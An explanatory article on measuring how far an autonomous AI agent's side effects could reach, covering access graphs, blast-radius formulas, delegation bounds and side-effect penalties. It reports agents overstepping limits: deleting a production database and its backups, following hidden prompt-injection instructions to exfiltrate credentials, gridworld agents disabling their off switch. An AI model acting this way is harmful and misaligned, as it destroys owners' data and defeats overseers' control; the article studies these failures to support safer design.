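# Measuring how far an autonomous agent's side effects could reach

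## What is counted when an agent's reach is measured

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by operating other software, for example to send email, edit files or book flights. An agent can damage anything it can operate, so people who deploy or regulate agents want to know how far its unwanted effects could spread. The simplest measure is a count of the systems or resources the agent touches. An agent with access to two databases seems able to cause less harm than one with access to two hundred.

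Suppose a small firm connects an AI office assistant to its email service, a shared calendar, a database of customer records, and a web browser that a filter restricts to one travel-booking site. A manager asks the assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a customer to Friday and tell the customer. How many systems does the assistant touch?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats software as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as "search the calendar" or "send an email". *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into those for perception, reasoning and action, and only action tools change things.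 An external system is a separately run service, database, device or account that the agent can read or change through a tool. A resource is a single thing inside a system, such as one message or one customer's record.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. If an assistant asked to move a meeting also deletes the old agenda, the deletion is a side effect. In *Negative side effects*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish damage to things unrelated to the goal from the exhaustion of resources that others need. An assistant that fills everyone's Friday with tentative bookings doesn't damage anything, but it uses up time that others need.

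### Three answers to one question

The first measure of reach is granted access, the set of systems and operations that the agent's configuration and credentials permit directly. The firm's agent has direct access to four systems: email, calendar, customer database and travel site.

The count from the run's log is smaller. The assistant looked up the customer's address, changed one calendar event and sent one email. Its footprint (the systems and resources it actually touched in that run) was three systems and three resources, and it changed something in only two of the systems.

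A third answer, which takes more investigation, is to count the reachable set, meaning everything the agent could affect, directly or through chains of credentials, services and other agents. Suppose the customer database copies every edited record to a billing service, an email to the support address opens a help desk ticket, and the travel site charges a company card. A second agent, in the finance department, picks up invoices that arrive by email, enters them in the ledger and pays the small ones from the firm's bank account without asking anybody. The assistant holds no credentials for the billing service, the help desk, the card account, the ledger or the bank, but it could affect all five through actions its settings allow. These five bring the reachable set to nine systems.

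| Quantity | The assistant's count | Evidence needed | How the count goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted access | 4 systems | Settings and credentials | It leaves out every chain |
| Reachable set | 9 systems | A trace of each connection leading outward | One overlooked connection makes it too small |
| Footprint | 3 systems | The log of a run | The next run may go elsewhere |

Computer scientists distinguished the first two quantities long before language models. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) credits the distinction to Mark Miller, who separated permission, the right to access an object directly, from authority, the possibility of invoking an object's behaviour without a direct link to it. In Miller's terms, the assistant has permission over four systems and authority over nine.

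Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The firm could not recover the backups because the same credentials could delete both the live database and the backup store, which the architecture diagram showed as separate. This is one person's account and does not show how often such failures happen. Jarmak concludes that an inventory of an agent's capabilities has to follow every path of delegation. An agent that cannot delete a snapshot itself may be able to assume an administrator's role, fetch a stored token, or ask a less restricted service to delete it.

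Measuring reach requires a rule for where to stop following a chain of effects. The assistant can write to anyone with an email address. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that an agent under a hard restriction could email a person and persuade them to take the forbidden action. If persuasion counts, the reachable set of any agent that can send email includes much of humanity, and the number is useless. The figure of nine depends on leaving people out. Jarmak offers a workable cut-off, which is to follow the effects of one mistake or compromise until something requires a new authorisation decision. The finance agent pays small invoices without such a decision, so the bank account is counted, but a payment that needs the accountant's signature is excluded on the assumption that she reads what she signs.

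Comparing the footprint with granted access shows how much of the access a task needed. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose the ratio of the two as a metric, though they have not yet measured it in deployed systems. They count effects, each one an action on a particular resource with its recipients and its size, because a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail goes to whom. The assistant used three of the four systems it had access to, and that ratio of 75% would suggest that its access fit the task well. The ratio is almost zero when effects are counted, because the assistant sent one email out of all those it was permitted to send to anyone.

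The same task can have different footprints depending on how an agent carries it out. Wei and Xiong give the example of one agent that drafts a report locally from approved records and another that prepares the same report by sending those records to a hosted analysis service, which involves an outside company.

### The unit problem

So far the example has counted systems, but a measure of reach could also count tools or records. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes a simulated office for testing agents that resembles the assistant's. The agent uses 26 tools to work on five databases, which hold 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 500 website-analytics records, 200 customers and 300 project tasks. Its reach is therefore 5 if we count databases, 26 if we count tools and 1,800 if we count records, and no fact about the office makes one of these the right figure.

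Each unit has its own problem. Merging two tools into one lowers the count from 26 to 25 without changing what the agent can do. The count of 1,800 rises if the inbox fills for a year, even though nobody has granted the agent anything new; Styles and Miller note that a real inbox has thousands of old messages and a real calendar has years of events. Counting systems avoids both problems, but it treats very unequal things as equal. A server with one settings file counts as one system, and so does a database with a million medical records. A single cloud login may give access to every server, database and backup a company owns.

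The browser is the worst case. If the firm removes the filter, the assistant still has the same tools, but the systems within its granted access go from four to every site on the web. Stein calls such tools general-purpose because they open unconstrained environments, and gives browser control and running arbitrary code as examples. With both an open browser and the mailbox, the assistant can also get into accounts on any online service that sends password-reset links to that mailbox, which it could not do with either tool alone. Adding up the reach of each tool separately would miss those accounts.

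Even a perfect list of systems would leave out how large the effects in each could be. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of an agent that can press, or not press, a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The button gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does would give it the maximum score, with hardly any impact on the world. Plain counts would also understate the button's impact, since it is one tool on one system.

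Counting kinds of resource instead of individual systems gets around some of this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers on the security of agents that accept third-party tools, identify nine "capability surfaces" that an agent may affect:

- the filesystem, meaning local files and directories
- the shell, through which an agent runs commands and starts programs
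- the network, including calls to other services
- the browser, with its open sessions and cookies
- credentials, such as stored passwords and access tokens
- cloud resources and the interfaces that control them
- code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software from them
- memory stores, both the agent's own persistent memory and the document collections it searches
- physical actuators, which have effects in the material world

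The scale stops at nine, so an unfiltered browser adds one to the count instead of several billion. The scale also reveals dangers that a count of systems would miss. In the review's opening scenario, a developer asks an agent to summarise the issues in a software project, and one issue contains hidden instructions. The agent reads a file of cloud credentials, sends the contents to an outside address and deletes the project's version history. Nearly all of this happens on one laptop, but it involves the filesystem, credentials, the network and a code repository.

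The scale works less well for the office assistant. Chen and colleagues designed it for resources on the machine where the agent runs. The assistant reaches email, calendar and customer records through calls to online services, so all three most naturally fall under "network". An assistant with thirty business systems would then score the same as one with three, because the scale's nine surfaces capture the variety of resources an agent can reach but not their number.

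### Why anyone counts

An agent cannot change what it cannot reach, so a complete list of the things within its reach includes everything its side effects could touch. This holds whether the agent misreads an instruction, pursues its task recklessly or follows an attacker's text. Counting what is on the list is therefore attractive because nobody has to predict what a language model will do. Jarmak gives so little weight to warnings in the prompt because they may change how the agent behaves but don't remove anything from the list.

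Only the reachable set supports this argument, because granted access omits the chains and a footprint describes a run that is already over. Unfortunately, nobody can read the reachable set off a settings page. The argument also covers only changes, and an agent can cause harm without changing anything. An agent with read-only access to the customer database cannot alter a record, but it can disclose anything it reads in what it writes. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that even a system that takes no input and only produces text could influence the person who reads it.

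In AI safety, concern with an agent's reach grew out of the side-effects problem. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't include the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many such objects to list. One remedy they discussed was to penalise influence as well as damage, so that the agent avoids positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Later researchers have proposed competing formal definitions of a side effect.

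In security and operations, the corresponding term is blast radius, roughly how far the damage from one failure or compromise can spread. Definitions differ in the details, so two firms that report the same blast radius may have measured different things. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, applies the term to cascades, distinguishing actions that stay inside a local sandbox from those that affect critical components elsewhere. It also describes methods that count every resource a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) admits only resources whose preassigned damage score fits within the remainder of a fixed budget.

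Under any of these definitions, reach measures the potential scope of a side effect, not how likely it is, how bad it would be, or how much harm actually follows. If the assistant sends an email to the wrong customer, the scope is every customer whose address it can look up, and the probability is how often it makes that mistake. The severity depends on whether the message contains a meeting time or another client's prices, and there may be no actual harm if the recipient deletes it unread. Reid and colleagues follow standard practice in making risk depend on both likelihood and severity, and a count of systems measures neither. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines severity as how many people an event affects and how badly. Reach has some bearing on the number of people but very little on how badly they are affected.

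Agents with the same scope can have very different probabilities of causing harm. In the simulated office, Styles and Miller gave 24 models the same 26 tools, five databases and 690 tasks, then compared the final state of the office with the correct one. Claude Fable 5 caused harmful side effects in 1.9% of tasks (about 13), and Mistral Small 4 in 44.3% (about 306). The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and the true gap between models could be narrower. Access did not vary, so it cannot explain the gap, and the experiment leaves open whether a given model would err more often with thirty systems than with five.

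## Formal measures of reach

The office assistant's four, nine and three were plain counts, in which every system adds one. Such a count can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A reads ten public sources, such as exchange rates and weather forecasts, and cannot change any of them. Agent B holds one credential, for a company's production database, the live copy the business runs on. That credential also opens the database's backup, and three services (a web shop, invoicing and delivery tracking) depend on the database. If we count the systems named in each agent's settings, A scores 10 and B scores 1.

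B is clearly the more dangerous of the two. To rank it that way, a measure must account for which systems lead to others, how much each one matters and how likely each is to be harmed, and someone has to supply that information.

### From a list to a graph

*CreepScope* (2026), a method for finding permissions that an agent keeps but no longer needs, represents each permission as a combination of tool, operation, resource and scope. It distinguishes granted access, the reachable set and the footprint at every step of a run. The excess is whatever the agent can reach but the task doesn't need, and it is more useful than a number because it lists the permissions to revoke. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) calls its version of the reachable set "effective authority".

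Both works end up measuring reach by the agent's grants. The simulator in *CreepScope* has no chains of credentials, so its granted and reachable sets are identical, and the elastic proposal estimates effective authority from the active grants. The reachable set is easy to define, but computing it requires a map of how credentials lead to further access.

The map is a graph with a dot for every credential and system, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever control of the first lets an agent affect the second. The reachable set is every system found by starting from what the agent holds and following arrows until none leads anywhere new. Each system counts once, however many routes lead to it. Agent A's sources lead nowhere further, so A stays at 10. Agent B's credential leads to the database and the backup, and the database leads to the three services, so B rises from 1 to 5.

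B's total combines two kinds of arrow, and published measures tend to follow only one. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) traces which credentials give access to which others. Its method would find the database and the backup but none of the three services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces which services depend on which, so its method would find the three services but miss the backup. The result also depends on the direction in which the arrows are followed. Software diagrams often draw an arrow from the service that makes a call to the service that answers it, but damage to the answering service spreads in the opposite direction. Following such a diagram forwards from B's database would wrongly suggest that nothing depends on it.

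*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) lists several real arrows from Microsoft's agent products. An agent can log in to other systems with the credentials of the person who built it, so an employee who is only allowed to talk to the agent gains some of the builder's access. If the agent requires no login, anyone with a link to it gains that access too. An agent can also start an automated workflow that starts another, each with its own stored connections, and whoever takes over one "blueprint" may control every agent identity made from it. Shamir's company sells the mapping software, and the article shows that such arrows exist but not how common they are. The software draws an arrow only where it can confirm one, which keeps false arrows off the map but means that the true reachable set may be larger than the one it reports.

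Even with a perfect map, it can be unclear which of two sets is smaller. If one contains the other, no count can rank the contained set as larger. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) measured how often permission grants can't be ranked by containment. Xu generated tasks from the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish what each permission allows, then looked for the smallest grant that would suffice for each task. There was no single smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's own groupings and about 30% of those on Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft's office and identity services), because several grants would suffice and none contained another.

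An agent can read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, some of which change data, in 10 services. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Xu compared such pairs by operations, write operations, services and administrative functions. These measures contradicted one another for 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7–23.4% of the Microsoft pairs. The tasks came from permission tables and not from agents at work, so the figures don't measure how often a deployed agent meets this problem.

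The choice between the two BigQuery permissions depends on which harm a firm fears, so a better unit of measurement would not settle it. A firm that fears altered data should prefer the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks may prefer the narrower one.

### Adding weights

Weights let a firm state which harm it fears. Taipale and Lainio give each service v a weight w(v) for the impact of losing it, and define the blast radius of a set S of compromised credentials or services as

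BR(S) = Σ w(v), summed over every v in Reach(S)

where Reach(S) is everything the arrows lead to from S. With every weight set to 1, the sum is the plain count of the reachable set.

If each of A's ten public sources has a weight of 0.1, and B's database and its backup have weights of 10 each and its three services 3 each, then A's weighted reach is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and B's is 10 + 10 + 3 × 3 = 29. The weights are guesses, but A's sources would need 29 times as much weight for the two agents to tie. If the scores were 25 and 29, a modest change in the weights could reverse the ranking.

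Taipale and Lainio go on to multiply each blast radius by the probability p(x) that an attacker compromises point x, and add up the results:

score = Σ p(x) × BR({x}), summed over every point x

In one worked example, six services each have weight 1. Service b can issue credentials for c, and e can issue them for f. The probability of compromise is 0.02 for b, 0.01 for e and zero for the rest. Since b and e each reach two services, the score is 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06. If a central issuer gives every service its own credential instead, b and e reach only themselves and the score falls to 0.03. The same six services still run and make the same calls to one another, so a count of services would not show the improvement.

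This score counts a service once for every point that leads to it. If two points, each with a 50% chance of compromise, both lead to a service of weight 10, the service adds 10 to the score. The exact expected loss is 7.5 if the compromises are independent, because the firm can lose the service only once. If the chances are 2% and 1%, the service adds 0.3 to the score, and the exact expected loss is 0.298. Taipale and Lainio use the simpler score because, within their model, it is never lower than the expected loss and is close to it when the probabilities are small.

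An expected figure can also fail to reflect the benefit of keeping systems apart. If a hundred services of weight 1 share one master key, and there is a 1% chance that someone steals it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Splitting the services into ten groups of ten, each with its own key and the same 1% chance of theft, leaves the expected loss at 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1, but the worst single theft now affects 10 services instead of 100. Taipale and Lainio prove this in general for keys with equal risk, and suggest reporting the largest single blast radius alongside the expected one. The largest is more relevant for an agent whose mistakes could bankrupt its owner.

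The test used a map of 32 services and 72 connections, derived from the public logs of a train-ticketing application. Using the score to divide the services into groups lowered the expected loss by up to 36% compared with a single group, without exceeding a limit on delay. The delays were measured, but the weights and probabilities were synthetic, and the test included no real attacks. The result shows that the formula changes how one would design a system, but not whether the new design would suffer less harm. The model also omits every route that doesn't involve credentials, such as a flaw in a service's own code.

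### From possible to expected damage

Weighted reach treats everything reachable as lost. Cai and colleagues ask instead how much each system would suffer from one particular action. Their program, GuardedAct, repairs failing web services. A language model proposes repairs from a menu of five actions, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change. The program tries each proposal on a simulated copy of the services, and scores action a on target t as

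B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a), summed over every service s within three hops of t

The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1. The second factor, p(s | a), is the estimated probability that the action degrades service s. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. GuardedAct sets p to the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded, so a p of 0.5 means the service was degraded for 30 seconds.

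The three-hop limit comes from a pilot study in which effects further away made up less than 2% of the observed degradation. That makes it reasonable to ignore distant slowdowns in similar applications. The limit would work poorly for a chain of credentials, because a stolen administrator's password works as well at the fifth hop as at the first, whereas a slowdown fades as it spreads. The traffic weights don't transfer well either, since a backup receives hardly any requests and GuardedAct would therefore give B's backup a weight near zero.

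If B issues a command that wipes everything its credential opens, the database and backup each have a probability of 1. Each dependent service has a probability of 0.5, since the shop may be able to run for a while on stored data. With the earlier weights, B's expected figure is 10 + 10 + 3 × 0.5 × 3 = 24.5. A's figure is 0 because A cannot change any of its sources. These figures describe particular actions, so B's would also be 0 if it only looked up an order. The measure counts degradation but not disclosure, so a command that copied the whole customer database to a stranger would score 0 as long as the database kept responding quickly.

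Unlike the other formulas here, this one has run inside a working system. Cai and colleagues injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test application with 30 running components, and compared four ways of repairing it.

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services the repair degraded | Actions passed to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
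| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model limited to five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

GuardedAct did best on recovery and on collateral damage, but the blast-radius formula explains only part of that result. Limiting the model to five actions accounts for more than half of the fall in damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%. Passing a third of the actions to people probably helped too. When Cai and colleagues made the program more cautious, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions passed to humans rose from 5% to 80% and recovery dropped from 94% to 65%. When they removed only the blast-radius predictor, recovery got worse in every scenario, but they don't report the effect on collateral damage. The test covers one application, and the predictor assumes a complete map of dependencies.

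The rule that decides which actions go ahead shows how a measure of reach can lose its force once it enters a larger formula. GuardedAct computes its confidence that it could undo an action as

confidence = 1 − (B(a) / largest B among the current proposals) × (1 − r)

where r is a fixed score for how reversible that type of action is, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for undoing a configuration change. Actions with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically. Undoing a configuration change can never score below 0.9, so it runs however large its blast radius. And because the formula divides by the largest value among the current proposals, multiplying every blast radius by a thousand would change none of the decisions. The gate responds to which proposal reaches furthest and ignores how far that is.

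B's 24.5 also assumes that B issues the destructive command. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, account for the probability of a harmful action in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by adapting a formula from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share it would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and the blast radius. If B sends the destructive command once in a thousand tasks, its expected harm is 0.0245 per task. Given the 23-fold gap between models in the simulated office, this probability can matter as much as anything on the map.

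### Reach along a chain of delegation

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, and each handover could widen what a mistake can reach. *Bounded Agents* describes a system in which this cannot happen and proves it. The system gives every resource r a score between 0 and 1:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope here is the number of people and systems affected, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. Each agent has a list of permitted resources and a budget, and every action uses up some of the budget. The agent's maximal blast radius is then the set

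{ r on the agent's list : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already spent }

Under the theorem, an agent's maximal blast radius always lies inside that of the agent that delegated to it, so a compromised sub-agent can reach only what its parent could reach.

The proof compares a parent with its child. The system computes the child's list by intersecting the parent's list with what the child's role allows, so everything on the child's list is also on the parent's. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and its spending is at least as large because it starts with the parent's spending as its balance. The child's remainder, which is its ceiling minus its spending, is therefore no larger than the parent's, so any resource whose score fits the child's remainder also fits the parent's. Every resource in the child's set thus passes both of the parent's tests. The same argument applies at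 each later handover, so the result holds along the whole chain by induction.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that a sub-agent inherits its parent's spending. Suppose a parent has a ceiling of 1 and has spent 0.5, so it can no longer use the production database, which scores 0.88. If it could create a sub-agent with the same ceiling and nothing spent, the sub-agent could use the database, and any agent could restore its budget by delegating. The parent's later spending must also count against the child's budget, or the child could end up with more left than the parent. The proof also requires each resource to have the same score for every agent in the chain.

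The first assumption, that lists only shrink, fails in some of the products Shamir describes. When an employee with few permissions invokes an agent that logs in as its builder, the agent can reach more than the employee can. The theorem does not cover chains like this, where reach grows. Its guarantee also applies only to actions that pass through the gateway, the program that checks each tool call. If B's credential also works outside the gateway, B can reach the backup even if it is not on B's list.

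The theorem rules out growth in reach but doesn't guarantee that reach will shrink. By default each handover keeps 70% of the ceiling, so a chain that starts at 1 continues with 0.7 and 0.49. The production database drops out of the set at the first handover, but an agent that works only with calendar entries could pass its whole set down several levels. The set also overstates what one agent can do. With 0.5 left in the budget, twenty calendar entries at 0.14 each all belong to the set because each fits the budget separately, but the agent could change only three of them.

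### Distances and maxima

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines blast radius as a distance between two actions rather than a sum. The distance depends on the smallest unit in a company's organisation chart that contains both actions' resources. It is 1/2 if that unit is the whole company and 1/8 if it is a division, and each further level the resources share divides it by four. The result is then multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for the sensitivity of the resources. In the paper's example, an action in the operations division and one in the corporate division are 0.875 apart, finance and engineering are 0.219 apart, and two actions within the financial controls team are 0.0137 apart.

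Parisel calls the result a "structural span" and adds that it does not measure how severe an operation is. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero because both concern the same resource. The span also does not measure how many systems an agent can affect. It is the largest distance between any two of the agent's actions, so two systems in distant divisions give the same span as two hundred. Suppose A's ten sources are web pages published by different divisions of B's company, while B's database and backup belong to one team. A's span would then be at least 0.5 and B's at most about 0.016, so the span would wrongly rank A above B, as the plain count did.

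Span is more useful for finding agents that bridge parts of an organisation that should stay separate. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the span between their actions reaches a chosen threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that the agents along these arrows can do. If the threshold is low enough to keep the arrow, the office assistant's effective autonomy includes paying invoices, because the finance agent reads its email. The threshold can also exclude important channels that have a small span. In Parisel's example, one agent passes release decisions to another through a queue, but the analysis drops this arrow because the span is only 0.0137.

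The trust-authorisation survey, *SoK*, scores the risk of an action as the largest of three numbers, for the confidentiality of the data, the irreversibility of the operation and the cascade scope, which is the survey's term for blast radius. The score deliberately excludes likelihood. With a maximum, unlike an average, a low score on one dimension cannot offset a high score on another. However, scope then affects the result only when it is the largest of the three. Deleting one irreplaceable file and deleting a thousand could both score 0.9 for irreversibility, and the extra 999 files would raise the overall score only if they pushed the scope score above 0.9.

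### Why sums miss interactions

Suppose the company moves the backup to a separate account that B's credential doesn't open. All of B's figures fall except the direct count.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B without the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems named in the settings | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Reachable systems | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Weighted reach | 1 | 29 | 19 |
| Weight × probability of degradation | 0 | 24.5 | 14.5 |

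The expected figure drops by 10, or about 41%, but the real loss would fall much further. If the backup is out of reach, the company can restore its data, and it loses some hours of business and whatever customers entered since the last copy. If both are deleted, it may have no record of who its customers are. Jarmak describes a database and backup that one credential can delete as being in a single "failure domain", and the backup offers little protection while it stays there.

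A sum gets this wrong because it adds the same 10 for the backup whatever else is lost. Suppose the harm to the company is 2 if it loses only the database, 1 if it loses only the backup (somebody has to make a new copy), and 50 if it loses both. No pair of weights fits all three numbers. Weights of 2 and 1 match the single losses but give 3 for the double loss, and weights that add up to 50 badly overstate at least one of the single losses.

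More accurate probabilities would not fix this. Suppose that either one credential opens both the database and the backup, or two separate credentials open one each. If every credential has a 1% chance of misuse, weights of 10 give an expected figure of 0.2 in both cases. With the losses of 2, 1 and 50, the single credential has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the two separate credentials are misused independently, both systems are lost only once in ten thousand cases, and the expected loss is about 0.035, which is fourteen times lower. Adding up weighted probabilities does not show the benefit of the most valuable thing the company could do, which is to make sure that one mistake cannot destroy both copies.

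Interactions can also reduce a resource's weight. If B leaks the database to a stranger, leaking the backup as well adds almost no harm, because it holds the same records. The backup should count for far more than 10 for deletion and about zero for disclosure, so its weight depends on the kind of harm as well as on what else the agent can reach.

Adding up the harm from separate agents causes a similar problem. Nagaraj and Lee point out that when agents respond to one another, total harm becomes "a fixed point rather than a sum". Suppose two agents would each make a certain error in 10% of cases if they worked alone, and each also copies half of the other's errors. Each agent's error rate h then roughly satisfies h = 0.1 + 0.5h, which gives 20%. Testing each agent separately and adding the results would miss half of the errors.

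The number of combinations of resources grows too quickly to give each one a weight. The 26 tools in the simulated office form 325 pairs and about 67 million combinations of any size. *Bounded Agents* instead handles interactions outside its blast-radius formula, with a list of types of action that must not occur together in one session, such as reading confidential data and sending messages to outsiders. Each setting it tested needed only three to nine forbidden pairs, because the list grows with the number of outcomes to prevent, not the number of tools. Some settings also needed forbidden sequences of actions, since an agent can copy a secret into an innocent-looking file before passing it on.

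The list protects only against combinations that somebody thought of. *Bounded Agents* reports a test in which the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data through a manipulated agent. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

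## Measuring side effects against a baseline

A count of systems, weighted or not, doesn't show which changes were unwanted. The office assistant touched three systems and changed something in two of them, both times at the manager's request. If it had also deleted the old agenda from the calendar, the count would still have been three.

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers in reinforcement learning tried to define a side effect precisely enough for an agent to learn to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and the designer usually writes a reward that covers only the task. Amodei and colleagues expected the resulting side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. Nobody can list every side effect beforehand, so *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer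 Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate search of each run for unrequested changes.

The alternative is to penalise change in general. At every step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where the baseline state is what the environment is compared with, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula does not separate requested changes from unrequested ones. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and the broken eggs count as a departure just as a broken vase does. The agent should break the eggs anyway because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, and it should walk around the vase because breaking it saves only a few steps. All of this depends on a well-chosen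 β.

### Counting what changed

The simplest choice for d is the number of features that differ from their starting values. If the assistant moves the meeting, sends the email and deletes the agenda, d is 3. Some benchmarks for today's agents use a related check that compares a database before and after a run.

This count gives the moved meeting and the deleted agenda equal weight, although anyone can move the meeting back and the agenda may be gone for good. The count also depends on how one describes the environment. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is unchanging if the description records only that the fan is on, and constantly changing if it records the position of the blades. Similarly, if the calendar stored a "last edited" time for every event, the assistant's count would rise from 3 to at least 4.

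The count also includes changes that the agent did not cause. If twelve customers write to the firm during the run, d rises from 3 to 15, and the assistant could lower it by deleting their emails. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent trying to minimize such a count would resist every source of change, including people's actions.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed to measure damage by the states that the agent can no longer bring about. A state here is a complete arrangement of the environment, so "reachable" has a different sense from the one it has in a graph of permissions. R(x → y) is 1 if the agent is already in state y and 0 if no route leads there from x. In between, it shrinks with the number of steps needed. Relative reachability is the average loss over all N states:

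d(current, baseline) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline → y) − R(current → y), 0), summed over every state y

The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. An older measure penalized the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state. Neither route allows that, because even if the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent took the short one. Relative reachability gives the corner route a higher penalty because it makes every state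 with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent took the longer route.

The measure was meant to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but it does so only weakly. Suppose an agent can break any of a hundred vases but cannot mend them, and that a state is a list of which vases are intact. If we ignore distance, R is always 0 or 1, and the agent can reach all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations from the baseline. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all hundred leaves only one combination reachable, so the penalty is just below 1, about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but someone has to supply those weights, as with weighted reach.

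### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects in terms of goals rather than states. It assumes that designers will often get the reward wrong and correct it later, which only helps if the agent hasn't already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. Nobody knows the correct goal in advance, but a broken machine in a factory interferes with many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue an arbitrary sample of goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

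For each sampled goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The method, called attainable utility preservation or AUP, compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The division makes the result independent of the units in which the goals are scored, and λ plays the role of β.

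One of the gridworlds in the test again has a crate that the agent can push into a corner. Suppose there are three sampled goals, and the agent could collect rewards of 10, 8 and 2 for them if it did nothing. If it pushes the crate into the corner, these figures become 4, 8 and 4. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27. If pushing the crate to the side changes only the first figure, from 10 to 9, the agent loses about 0.03. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 by either route, so the agent should prefer to push the crate to the side.

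Turner and colleagues drew the goals at random, and none was written to protect the crate. Five were still enough to keep the crate out of the corner. This supports their view that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, at least in a world of a few dozen states.

In the example, the third goal became easier, from 2 to 4, and AUP penalised that as well. Turner and colleagues were concerned that an agent might disable its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can collect nothing more, so disabling the switch makes nearly every goal more attainable. A measure that counts only losses gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone. In their gridworld with an off switch, the agents that counted only losses disabled it, and AUP with its full settings did not. AUP would also penalise an agent for giving itself a new password, which has damaged nothing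 yet but lets the agent do more. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

### The choice of baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and a bad one can make an agent more harmful than no penalty at all.

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record. In a gridworld built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to its goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with no penalty mostly left the dish alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility, measured against the starting state, took the dish off the belt and scored 0.

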